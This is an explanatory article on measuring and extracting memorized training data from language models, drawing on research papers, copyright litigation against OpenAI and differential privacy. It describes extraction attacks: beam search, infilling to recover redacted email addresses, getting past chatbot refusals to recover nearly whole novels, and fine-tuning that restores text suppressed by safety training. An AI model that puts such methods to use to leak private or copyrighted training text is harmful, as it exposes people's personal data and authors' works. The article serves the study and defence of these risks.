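*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* gives an example from Pythia 12B. Given the first 50 tokens of a training passage, the model reproduced the next 36 correctly under greedy decoding. The correct 37th token was only the second most likely, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the rest of the output diverged from the original. Under top-k sampling with k = 40, the model reproduces the passage's next 50 tokens verbatim 16.2 percent of the time. If it samples the correct 37th token, the correct token is the most likely one at every remaining step.

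Hayes and colleagues therefore define extraction with two numbers. A passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent attempts from the same prompt produce it at least once with probability p or more. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, this condition is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p, which means n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

For the Pythia passage, 17 attempts give a 95 percent chance of success. The greedy test is the special case in which both n and p equal 1.

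A researcher can measure q without sampling by running the model once over the prompt and the true continuation together, which gives the probabilities of all the correct tokens. *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) explains that this takes less time than greedy generation, which produces the tokens one after another. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula on 250 passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each, and the observed success rates matched the predicted ones.

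They deliberately don't recommend values for n and p, because the acceptable risk depends on the text. A developer may not care if a model often produces a stock phrase, but producing someone's phone number is more serious. Someone who collects several candidate numbers can check them by other means, so getting the right one on the sixth try may be as useful as getting it on the first.

### Adding up the near-verbatim copies

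Llama 1 13B reproduces the rest of the *Great Gatsby* sentence that begins "They were careless people, Tom and Daisy" exactly with a probability of 0.1431, or about one time in seven. The greedy output, which ends with an ellipsis where the original has a period, is slightly more likely, at 0.1477. A third version, two edits away from the original, has a probability of 0.0671. The probability of generating one of these three versions is therefore 0.358, and a reader would recognize any of them as Fitzgerald's sentence.

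There are many more such versions, too many for anyone to add up all their probabilities. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a given 50-token passage in at most two positions, and allowing insertions and deletions increases that number. The model would have to score each text separately, although nearly all of them are nonsense and have negligible probability.

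Sampling avoids having to list the near-verbatim versions of a passage, but it takes many samples. If those versions have a combined probability of one in a thousand, 100,000 samples will contain about 100 of them, and the estimate of that probability will typically be off by about 10 percent. Cooper and colleagues think a reliable estimate needs roughly that many. For a book with tens of thousands of passages, that would mean billions of samples.

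Their alternative is a form of beam search that keeps 20 partial continuations at a time. At each step it extends every one of them with each of the 40 most likely next tokens, which gives 800 candidates, and keeps the 20 with the highest probability. At the last step it returns all 800. The researchers then select the outputs within five edits of the original, where an edit replaces, inserts or deletes one token, and add up their probabilities. The sum can't exceed the true total probability of all outputs within five edits, because the 800 outputs are distinct texts and the model has computed the exact probability of each. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

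This narrow search finds most continuations with a probability above 1 in 1,000 because they consist mostly of the most likely token at each step. Any other token has a probability of at most one half, so ten of them would bring a continuation's probability below 1 in 1,000, whatever the remaining tokens were. A continuation above that level must therefore have the most likely token in at least 41 of 50 places, and the search tends to keep such continuations at each step.

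For the *Gatsby* passage, the search finds near-verbatim versions with a total probability of at least 0.716, five times that of the exact text. Three attempts are enough for a 95 percent chance of getting a near-verbatim version, compared with 20 for the exact words. In another test, on a passage with a total probability of about one percent, the search found 89 percent of the total that the researchers estimated from 10,000 samples. Twenty random samples for that passage contained no match.

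The same researchers measured 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B in four ways.

| | Exact copies only | Copies within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy output matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 1 in 1,000 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Including near-verbatim copies raises the share of passages that count as extractable from 1.42 to 2.57 percent, more than four times the share that the usual greedy test finds. Rates for 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the training cutoff stayed close to zero on all four measures, so the looser criteria don't seem to be counting ordinary predictable text.

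A guarantee about exact copies alone would miss some passages that a model can reproduce almost verbatim. With Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 overlapping passages reached the threshold only when the researchers counted near-verbatim copies. For 1,289 of these, the probability of the exact text was zero because at least one of its tokens was not among the 40 most likely. In some of these cases, the near-verbatim versions had a combined probability of more than 0.85. The differences were typically as small as a space after a dash.

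### Measuring a whole book

Research on memorization usually reports an average rate over randomly chosen passages. For Llama 3.1 70B and Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 pirated books that Meta used in training, the average is about 0.6 percent. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* shows that this average is misleading for individual books, since the same model has memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*.

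The researchers tested 14 models on 200 books, half of them chosen at random. They took the first 100 tokens of a book, used the first 50 as the prompt, and computed the probability that the model would continue with the other 50. Then they moved forward ten characters and repeated the measurement through the book, which produced about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. The overlap matters because outsiders don't know how the developer divided the book for training, and a small shift in the starting point can change the result. The final figure, coverage, is the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one continuation whose probability is above a chosen threshold.

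Coverage varies widely between books. In Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* is 91 percent at a threshold of 0.01, and 43 percent even at a threshold of 0.5. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, it is below 0.4 percent at both thresholds. Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2 percent at a threshold of 0.001.

The threshold of 1 in 1,000, which the researchers used for their main results in 2025, was cautious. They also tested Llama models on novels published after training. In one of these novels, excluding the copyright notice and some popular quotations, the most predictable of about 62,000 passages had a probability of around 1 in 10 quadrillion. A passage from a training book could therefore have a probability far below 1 in 1,000 and still be clearly distinguishable from unseen prose.

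In the first-principles paper, Cooper and colleagues then set a separate threshold for each book. They paired four books from Books3 with later books by the same authors, which served as controls. The control for *The Da Vinci Code* was Dan Brown's *The Secret of Secrets*, and the control for *The Hunger Games* was Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, both published in 2025. They removed quotations of older text from the controls, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" that recur in *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They then scored every overlapping passage of each control and used the highest score, rounded up to the next power of ten, as the threshold.

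| Book in the training data | Threshold | Text above the threshold | Text at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | 10⁻²⁴ | a single passage | not reported |

Each threshold depends on the most predictable passage in one control book, so a different control might have set a higher threshold. Two results suggest that this would not change the findings much. Most of the text above each threshold exceeds it by a factor of at least 100,000. Also, *Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder, was in the training data, but only one of its passages scored higher than everything in its control. If ordinary differences between two novels by the same author were enough to cross the threshold, more of that book should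 have crossed it.

### From bits to queries

A passage of *The Da Vinci Code* that only just passes the threshold has a probability of 10⁻²¹ per attempt. For a probability q this small, log(1 − q) is very close to −q, so the formula for the number of attempts simplifies. A 95 percent chance of success takes

n ≈ 3 / q

attempts, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the passage at the threshold, that is 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand a second, they would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

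For a passage with a code length of L bits, q = 2⁻ᴸ, so

n ≈ 3 × 2ᴸ

Every additional bit of code length doubles the number of queries. A probability of 10⁻²¹ corresponds to about 70 bits, and 10⁻²⁷ to about 90.

| Code length of the passage | Queries for a 95% chance | Time at 1,000 queries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 bits (the *Gatsby* passage) | 20 | a fiftieth of a second |
| 10 bits | 3,100 | 3 seconds |
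| 15 bits | 98,000 | a minute and a half |
| 30 bits | 3.2 billion | 5 weeks |
| 50 bits | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 107,000 years |
| 70 bits | 3.5 × 10²¹ | 112 billion years |

A budget of 100,000 queries is therefore enough to sample passages of up to about 15 bits, or 0.3 bits per token. A thousand times as many queries, 100 million, would raise that limit by only ten bits.

A model can compress a text greatly without bringing it within this range. At 2.7 bits per token, the rate for Llama 2 13B on web pages, an ordinary 50-token passage takes about 135 bits. If a model has memorized enough of the passage to encode it in 30 bits, it has saved more than three quarters of the code length, but a user would still need about three billion samples to see the passage. At 70 bits, the model still saves nearly half, but extracting the passage by sampling is infeasible.

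Sampling would miss most of the memorized text in *The Da Vinci Code*. Within 100,000 queries per passage, the tested prompts would produce 12.3 percent of the book exactly, or 18.7 percent if copies within five edits count. Another 56 percent of the book passes the exact threshold, so it is compressed well enough to show that the model has learned it, but not well enough for sampling to produce it within that many queries.

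At the very low probabilities near the threshold, the near-verbatim measure finds less of the book than the exact measure (51.5 percent versus 68.5 percent), even though every exact copy is also a near-verbatim copy. The near-verbatim figure is lower because it comes from a search that can miss unlikely continuations, while the researchers can compute the probability of the exact text directly, however small it is.

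The query count doesn't reflect the difficulty of recognizing the right answer. After 100,000 attempts, an attacker may have tens of thousands of different continuations, and someone who doesn't already own the book can't easily tell which one Brown wrote. But the attempts can be spread across many people. If a million users each enter the same prompt once, about ten of them will see a passage that has a probability of 1 in 100,000.

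### Whether text beyond the budget is safe

Each of these probabilities applies to one prompt and one sampling rule, so it is a lower bound on the best attack's chance of recovering the text. Text that seems impossible to extract may be easy to extract with a different prompt or sampling rule.

The number of attempts that random sampling needs to produce a passage grows exponentially with the passage's code length, because every token has to come out right in the same attempt. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it can produce even a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ on the first try if the correct token is the most likely one at every step.

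Beam search extends this to texts near the path. Cooper and colleagues ran it on *The Da Vinci Code*, generating 800 outputs per prompt. These outputs included exact copies of passages covering 10.4 percent of the book, or 17.1 percent when near-verbatim copies are counted too. This is almost as much as 100,000 samples per passage would yield, but it takes only about as much computation as 20 samples. Beam search also found text that the samples would probably have missed, amounting to 1.8 percent of the book for exact copies and 2.3 percent for near-verbatim ones. An attacker without the book would again have to choose among the 800 outputs. Taking the most probable one recovers 6.1 percent of the book exactly and 13.6 percent near-verbatim. The attacker also needs the model's token probabilities, which anyone can compute for an open model such as Llama.

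A longer prompt can matter even more. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the 2025 study measured coverage at the 1-in-1,000 threshold of about 12.5 percent with 50-token prompts and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts from the book, so most of the novel had looked safe only because the prompts were short. But parts of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates, stayed below the threshold at every length up to 800 tokens, and the gains in coverage shrank as the prompts grew.

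These tests prompt the model with long passages from the book, which someone without a copy would not have, but at least one book could be extracted without them. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" from *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and let it continue by beam search, 50 tokens at a time, with its own earlier output as the prompt. When the model stopped at the end of a chapter, their program inserted the next chapter number. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in formatting, such as spacing and capital letters. The researchers describe this as an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested.

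### Models that fill in blanks

All the attacks so far start from the beginning of a passage, because models like Llama write from left to right. Diffusion language models instead start with a text in which some or all tokens are masked, and fill in the masked positions over several steps, in any order. So a user can supply the text on both sides of a gap and ask for the middle.

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, extended the definition by Hayes and colleagues to diffusion language models. A passage with a given set of masked positions counts as extractable if, with probability p, at least one of n independent attempts restores all of them exactly. This probability depends on how many steps the model takes. When the model fills in several tokens in one step, it predicts each without seeing the others. With smaller steps, tokens it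 has already restored correctly can help it predict later ones. They proved that, for a fixed order of filling in tokens, using smaller steps never lowers the chance of an exact copy, as long as additional correct context never makes the remaining tokens harder to recover.

Researchers trained LLaDA 8B, an open diffusion model, on the Enron emails, a public collection of messages from the bankrupt energy company. They then tested it on 3,000 passages that contained an email address. When the model filled in all the masked tokens at once, 9 of the addresses had at least a 50 percent chance of appearing within 10,000 attempts. When it filled them in one at a time, 179 did. Developers normally adjust this setting for speed, but here it changed the number of exposed addresses by a factor of about 20.

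Luo and colleagues also trained a diffusion model and a left-to-right model on the same data, each with 1.1 billion parameters. In the same test, the left-to-right model exposed 213 addresses and the diffusion model exposed 16. However, this comparison used only the text before each address as a prompt, which is the kind of prompt that best suits a left-to-right model.

Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, tested other arrangements of visible and hidden text. They trained LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, a second diffusion model, on 10,000 documents for five rounds, then hid 50 tokens of each 100-token snippet. LLaDA restored 0.18 percent of the snippets exactly when given the first 50 tokens, and 0.41 percent when given 25 tokens at each end. Dream restored 0.04 percent and 0.14 percent, so splitting the same amount of context between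 both ends more than tripled its rate.

When the hidden tokens were scattered at random, LLaDA recovered 56 percent of them but only 0.37 percent of whole snippets. Much of the 56 percent is probably guesswork, because a missing word is easy to predict when its neighbors are visible. The snippet figure is harder to explain by guesswork, because if every hidden token had an independent 56 percent chance, the model would restore all 50 in about one of every four trillion snippets. The successes must therefore be concentrated in a few snippets that the model restores almost perfectly. Without a test on unseen text, the experiment can't show how many of these snippets the model had memorized and how many were just repetitive.

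The risk was greatest when the attacker had all of the text except the private details. Wang and Asokan consider an organization that trains a model on its internal emails and later has to release them with personal details blacked out. They trained LLaDA on 10,000 Enron messages for five rounds, hid only the email addresses, and had it fill them in from the surrounding text. It recovered 40.5 percent of the addresses exactly, compared with 16.3 percent when it was given only the text before each one. Before this training, the model recovered 1.4 percent, so few of the correct answers can be lucky guesses.

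Left-to-right models can also use the text after a gap, with a little more work. An attacker can generate several candidates from the text before the gap, add the text that follows to each, and keep the candidate that makes the whole most probable. When Llama 2 7B had the same training on Enron messages, using 16 candidates per address raised the share of recovered addresses from 35.9 percent to 49.9 percent. With either kind of model, someone who has the redacted emails can recover addresses that they could not have recovered using the text before the gap alone.

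## Deployed chatbots under ordinary use and under attack

Memorization is harder to measure in a commercial chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude than in an open model like Llama 3.1 70B. Outsiders usually see only the chatbot's answers, not the probability of each token. Developers also train these chatbots to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and some filter the output. A low extraction rate may mean that the model memorized little of a text, or that the safeguards blocked it.

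How much training text a chatbot reproduces also depends heavily on whether the user is trying to extract it. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT reproduced news publishers' articles word for word in about one in 830,000 sampled conversations. Researchers who tried to extract a famous novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 95.8 percent of it.

### What turns up in ordinary conversations

The figures for ordinary use come from lawsuits in New York, where *The New York Times*, other news publishers and a group of authors are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI filed a separate *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in each case. The one in the publishers' case reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word copies of the publishers' text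 in this sample. The one in the authors' case reports 14 exact or nearly exact copies of passages from the authors' 212 books. Both also give the results of the other side's searches.

| Who searched | Texts | Copies found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | News articles | 1 in 830,000 conversations |
| *The New York Times* and the Daily News group | News articles | 1 in 910,000 |
| Ziff Davis, the owner of CNET | News articles | 1 in 5 million |
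| Center for Investigative Reporting | News articles | 1 in 12.5 million |
| *The Intercept* | News articles | 1 in 50 million |
| OpenAI's expert | Books | 1 in 1.4 million |
| The authors | Books | 1 in 3.5 million |

If OpenAI has reported its opponents' figures correctly, both sides found very little copying in the conversations they searched. The copied passages were also short. Twelve of the 14 book passages had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. The longest news passages OpenAI lists had 29 and 43 words.

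A rare event can still happen often in a service this large. OpenAI says over a billion people use its models. If each of them had one conversation, a rate of one in 830,000 would produce about 1,200 copied passages from these publishers' articles alone.

The logs give only indirect evidence about whether ChatGPT recites training text to people who didn't ask for it. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026), a trade-press report on the filings, OpenAI's expert reviewed 68 alleged copies from 108 million conversations and concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them. In the other five, or about one conversation in 22 million, the user might have received a publisher's words without realizing it. But users can recognize a source without having requested the text, so the review doesn't establish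 a rate of unprompted leakage. The searches also covered only the plaintiffs' works, so they provide no evidence about leaked phone numbers or medical details.

### Gaps in the conversation sample

The publishers argue that the sample of 20 million conversations is not representative. In a July 2026 motion, they asked the court to penalize OpenAI for withholding evidence, alleging that it had deleted or replaced about 10 percent of the conversations selected for the sample (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI first delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, and the magistrate judge called it unusable. OpenAI delivered a less redacted version in January 2026, but the publishers say it still hides many of their names and web domains. A search for the exact wording of a passage can miss it if a name in the middle is redacted.

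The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat "substantial and systematic" copying as an established fact. That finding would be a penalty for OpenAI's conduct rather than a measurement of copying, and the public version of the motion contains no competing rate. The court had not ruled on the motion when the two sides filed their main briefs in September.

The replaced conversations alone probably don't change the result much. If they had contained copies at ten times the rate of the others, the overall rate would have roughly doubled, to one in 440,000. For one conversation in 10,000 overall to contain a copy, about one in 1,000 of the replaced conversations would have had to contain one.

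A bigger gap is that the sample covers only conversations from the consumer version of ChatGPT. News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI destroyed nearly all its logs from the API, the interface that lets software send prompts to a model automatically. Anyone extracting text on a large scale would probably use the API, so the sample is weak evidence about deliberate attacks.

Part of the publishers' complaint is that the sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched a web page while answering a question. If ChatGPT copies from an article it has just fetched, the text comes from the web page and not from the model's weights, so this part of the complaint is not about training data.

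Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, all from before the company introduced a filter to block copied text. Together with the first 20 million, these make 108 million, the number of conversations the authors searched. The authors found a lower rate of copying in the larger set than OpenAI's expert had found in the smaller one, even though the larger set included conversations from before the filter. This doesn't show that the filter was useless, because the two sides ran separate searches and OpenAI had itself described the older logs as "non-representative" when it opposed handing them over.

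### Tests that try to force an answer

OpenAI's expert also tested the models directly. In the publishers' case, he sent prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. He then took 19 articles, one from each of 19 news outlets, and used more than 9,400 adversarial prompts to try to make the models recite them. ChatGPT reproduced an average of 2.3 percent of each article. Both samples were random, so the difference probably comes mostly from the prompts.

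Even the result of zero is consistent with many works being extractable. When none of 710 randomly chosen articles can be extracted, the 95 percent upper limit on the true share of extractable articles is about 3/710, or 0.4 percent. The publishers' claims cover more than 10.8 million works, according to PPC Land, so the same kind of prompt could have extracted up to about 45,000 of them.

In a much larger attempt, OpenAI reports, the publishers' experts sent more than 250 million prompts, using some models that were never public and settings unavailable in ChatGPT. They recovered some text from fewer than 2.6 percent of the works, and on average less than 4.4 percent of each of those, which is fewer than 44 words of a 1,000-word article.

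This is one litigant's account of its opponents' experiments, and the percentages make the results look small. If the 2.6 percent applied to all 10.8 million works, that would be about 280,000 works. The total also includes works that may never have been in the training data. PPC Land reports that OpenAI sees no evidence of copying for roughly 4.5 million. Counting only the other 6.3 million would raise the share to as much as 4.5 percent.

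The publishers' tests also used few prompts per work, an average of about 23 (250 million prompts across 10.8 million works). Even if all 23 had targeted the same passage, they would have had a 95 percent chance of extracting it only if each prompt had at least about a one-in-eight chance of doing so.

The authors' expert concentrated on far fewer texts. He sent more than 5.3 million prompts about the 212 books, an average of 25,000 per book, and nearly all the prompts contained passages from the books. The longest unbroken passage he obtained was 1,899 words from George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI emphasizes that this is only 0.62 percent of the novel, but that figure counts only the longest single passage, not the total amount extracted. An unbroken passage of that length is also very strong evidence that the model had memorized that part of the book.

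The public filings don't settle how much text from the plaintiff authors' books users can get from ChatGPT. OpenAI states that the plaintiffs admit ChatGPT does not give users even excerpts. But a section of Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that the models reproduce their material to users. Redactions hide much of the evidence on both sides, and the available percentages from the plaintiffs' tests are those OpenAI chose to report.

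### Novels recovered from commercial models

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues used a simple attack to make an early version of ChatGPT output training data word for word. They did not try to recover long copyrighted works.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried this with four commercial models in August and September 2025. They mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized. They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening and had it continue for as long as it would. Their score is the share of the book that appears in the output in long, nearly exact blocks, so scattered short matches don't count. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, with one run per model.

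| Model | Share of the novel recovered | Did the researchers have to overcome a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

GPT-4.1 took about 20 times as many attempts as Claude to get started, then refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. The 4.0 percent of the novel extracted from it therefore reflects where it stopped, not how much of the novel its weights contain. The researchers warn against ranking the models by these results because they used different settings for each model and did not try to find the most that each would output.

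The researchers tested 11 copyrighted books, and Claude produced almost the entire text of two of them. Most of their other attempts recovered 10 percent of a book or less. Because the researchers chose books that another model had memorized heavily, the method would probably recover less of a typical book. On the other hand, the method fails if the model can't continue a book's opening, so it could miss later chapters that the model had memorized well.

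This attack requires much less of the book's text than the authors' expert used in court. Someone without a copy of the book could try it, because the opening sentences of a famous novel are easy to find online.

Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application. When the 90 days ended in December, Ahmed and colleagues found that their method still worked on some of the systems.

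### Further training can restore suppressed text

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, tested whether further training could make models recite books they had not recited before. Several companies let paying customers do this kind of training on commercial models, using their own data.

The researchers trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 further to turn plot summaries into prose. They then tested the models with summaries of 81 copyrighted books, by 47 authors, that were not used in this extra training. They generated 100 outputs for each excerpt. Coverage is the share of a book's words that fall in matching runs of five or more words.

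Before the extra training, GPT-4o's output covered an average of 7.4 percent of a book and never matched more than 26 words in a row. When the researchers trained the three models on one author's books and tested them on other authors' books, average coverage was 48.5 percent. The main version of this test used only Haruki Murakami's novels for the extra training. Those novels do not contain the text of the other authors' books, so the models must have either memorized the matching text earlier or composed it from the summaries.

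Most of the matches are too short to distinguish between these explanations, which was one of Cooper's objections to the study. About 77 percent of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words. Only 5.6 percent, or about 2.7 percent of an average book, were in runs of 50 words or more. The long runs are much better evidence, and some books had many of them. After the extra training, GPT-4o reproduced 69 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words. The longest run in the study exceeded 460 words.

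Another experiment suggests that the long matches required more than learning the task. Liu and colleagues repeated the training with either Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, or machine-written stories, and tested both versions on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. The Woolf training worked about as well as the Murakami training, but training on the machine-written stories produced almost no long matches. The researchers think that training on books the models had already seen reactivates other text stored during the original training.

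Cooper also objected that the study had no controls. Liu and colleagues did compare the test books with unrelated books and with the outputs generated for those books, and found far fewer matches in both cases. These comparisons answer only part of the objection, because they measure accidental overlap between different books, not how much of an unseen book a model could reconstruct from a detailed summary of it.

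The researchers could observe the effect of safety training more directly in Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released the model as it was before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The earlier version readily produced text from the books, while the later one produced hardly any. Extra training on Murakami's novels restored most of what the later version had stopped producing. As in the experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues, much of the text had been suppressed but not erased.

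### Why the rates are compatible

Suppose that a fraction f(x) of conversations contain the prompt x, and that the chatbot answers this prompt with protected text with probability q(x). If each conversation contains one prompt, the rate of copying in the logs is

rate = Σₓ f(x) × q(x)

This rate is an average weighted by what people ask, whereas a guarantee against extraction has to limit the largest q(x). If one conversation in ten million contains a prompt that always produces a certain passage, that prompt adds only one in ten million to the rate, but anyone who knows it can get the passage every time.

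A single model could therefore copy text in one of every 830,000 ordinary conversations and also recite most of a novel to someone who knows how to prompt for it. These two results, however, come from different companies' models. GPT-4.1's 4.0 percent is a share of one famous novel, whereas the publishers' figure of under 4.4 percent is an average over many works, excluding those from which their experts extracted nothing.

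OpenAI argues that no ordinary user would think of the techniques its expert used on the 19 articles, let alone try them. That is reasonable for ordinary users, but a determined attacker doesn't need many resources. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, by More, Ganesh and Farnadi, notes that in September 2024 OpenAI's cheapest paid tier, at $5, allowed 3,500 requests a minute to GPT-3.5. If that were the only limit, the paper's 5.3 million prompts would take about a day, and the publishers' 250 million about seven weeks. The attacker would still have to pay for the output.

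An attacker can also combine methods. More and colleagues count a passage as extracted if any of several prompts, sent to any of several versions of a model, produces it. The combined total is at least as high as the best single method's, and it is higher whenever another method finds a passage that the best one missed.

In experiments on Pythia, longer prompts usually worked better, but some passages came out only with shorter ones. Deleting random words from the prompt made extraction much less successful on average, but it also extracted a few passages that the intact prompt had not. Using several versions of the model saved at different points in training raised the number of extracted passages by up to half, and combining methods doubled the number. Removing duplicates from the training data lowered the totals, but a combined attack still found more than any single one.

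None of these tests therefore sets an upper limit on what the next attacker can extract, since that attacker can start with every published method and add a new one. More and colleagues point out that companies also release models in several sizes and update them often, so an attacker may have access to several models trained on much of the same data. The attacker obtains a passage if any one of these models outputs it, even if the others do not.

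The results also go out of date quickly. The lawsuits concern models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, and the newest models in the two book studies came out in 2025. A later model has different weights and safeguards and probably different training data, so it could leak more or less than these did.

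## Differential privacy: a proven bound compared with measured leakage

The tests described so far can find leaks but can't show that there are no others, because there are too many prompts to try. Differential privacy restricts how a developer trains the model, so that one proof covers every prompt. With a fairly strict setting, it guarantees that an attacker's chance of recovering a random nine-digit number that appears in one training record is at most about 7 in a billion. If the number appears in ten records, the bound rises to 49 percent.

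### The definition

Training involves randomness, such as the order in which the software processes the data, so one dataset can lead to many different sets of weights. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006 to limit how much a single record can change the probabilities of the results. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them has an extra record. A training method is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

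Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S]

At ε = 0, no record has any effect, so the model learns nothing from its data. At ε = 2, adding or removing a record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 7.4. This limits membership inference. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues explain in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) that an attacker facing two equally likely possibilities can guess right at most 73 percent of the time at ε = 1. At ε = 2, the limit is 88 percent.

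The definition covers all prompts without mentioning them. An attack is a procedure that takes a model and returns an answer. If S is the set of models for which the attack returns a particular answer, the inequality limits how much one record can change the probability of that answer. The limit holds for attackers who read the weights, send unlimited queries or use methods nobody has invented yet.

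### Clipping and noise

Developers usually achieve differential privacy with a method called DP-SGD, which Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) describe in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*. In ordinary training, the software takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which is a list of numbers showing how to change every weight to predict that example better. It then adjusts the weights using the sum of the gradients. DP-SGD makes two changes:

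1. It shortens ("clips") every gradient longer than a fixed length C to exactly C.
2. It adds random noise to the sum, drawn separately for each weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ × C.

Without clipping, one unusual example could change the weights so much that no fixed amount of noise would hide the change. Noise is still needed after clipping, because someone who knew all the other examples could otherwise subtract their gradients from the sum and find the gradient of the unknown one.

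Every training step reveals a little more about the training data, so ε grows with the number of steps, T. If each example has probability q of being in a given batch, ε is roughly q√(T log(1/δ))/σ, where δ is a small allowance explained below. Larger batches help the model learn despite the noise, because the software adds noise once per batch while the useful signal grows with the number of examples.

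### A limit on guessing a secret

Suppose that one training record contains a random nine-digit number. If the developer had left that record out, the model would hold no information about the number, and an attacker's single guess would be right with a probability of one in a billion. Including the record multiplies the probability of each possible answer by at most e^ε. Therefore

Pr[the attacker recovers the secret] ≤ e^ε × (chance of guessing it without the model)

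At ε = 2, the limit is 7.4 in a billion. An attacker who collects n answers from the model has n guesses, which multiplies the limit by n.

If k records contain the number, adding them to the dataset one at a time takes k steps, and each step can multiply the probability by up to e^ε. All k records together can therefore multiply it by up to e^(kε). The table shows these limits at ε = 2.

| Records containing the number | Limit for one guess | Limit for 100,000 guesses |
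|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 in a billion | 0.07% |
| 2 | 55 in a billion | 0.5% |
| 4 | 3 in a million | 30% |
| 5 | 1 in 45,000 | none |
| 7 | 1 in 830 | none |
| 10 | 49% | none |
| 11 | none | none |

The guarantee in the earlier example allowed a success rate of one percent within 100,000 queries. For this secret, ε = 2 meets that limit if no more than two records contain the number.

For eleven records the formula gives a limit of 3.6, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) uses a tighter version that also applies the definition to the attacker's chance of failing. That version gives a limit of 93 percent, which is hardly more useful.

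Differential privacy limits min-entropy leakage to at most ε × log₂ e bits per record, or 2.9 bits at ε = 2. At that ε, eleven records containing the same nine random digits can leak up to 31.7 bits, which is more than the 29.9 bits in the digits. For a 128-bit encryption key, the bound on the probability of guessing the key stays below 1 until 45 records contain it. These bounds can be small enough to be useful for security, unlike those from Fano's inequality.

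DP-SGD satisfies a weaker form of this definition, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. Kaissis and colleagues show that the probability of recovering a secret is then at most e^ε times the chance of guessing it blindly, plus δ. δ has to be tiny because it permits complete failures. A method that published one randomly chosen record out of a billion and ignored the rest would have ε = 0 and δ of one in a billion. Gaussian noise doesn't fail in this way, but the values of ε and δ alone can't rule out such a failure.

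All these probabilities cover the randomness of training and of the secret itself, so they describe a training method, not a finished model. Someone who receives only the model can't check the claim by querying it. Che and colleagues proved that no one can reliably estimate from such queries how much a model's behavior depends on one record, because the answer also depends on the model that training would have produced without that record.

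### Secrets that are easy to guess

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) extends the limit to approximate recovery and uses the term "reconstruction robustness" for this protection. An auditor first decides how close a reconstruction must be to count as a success. For a photo of a car, a readable license plate might be enough. The auditor then works out the best chance of success for an attacker who never sees the model. Under ε-differential privacy, seeing the model multiplies that chance by at most e^ε.

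Balle and colleagues also attacked image classifiers, assuming that the attacker knew every training image except one. They trained a second network to reconstruct the missing image from a classifier's weights. It recovered recognizable images from ordinary classifiers but failed on those trained with differential privacy, even at values of ε too large to prevent membership inference.

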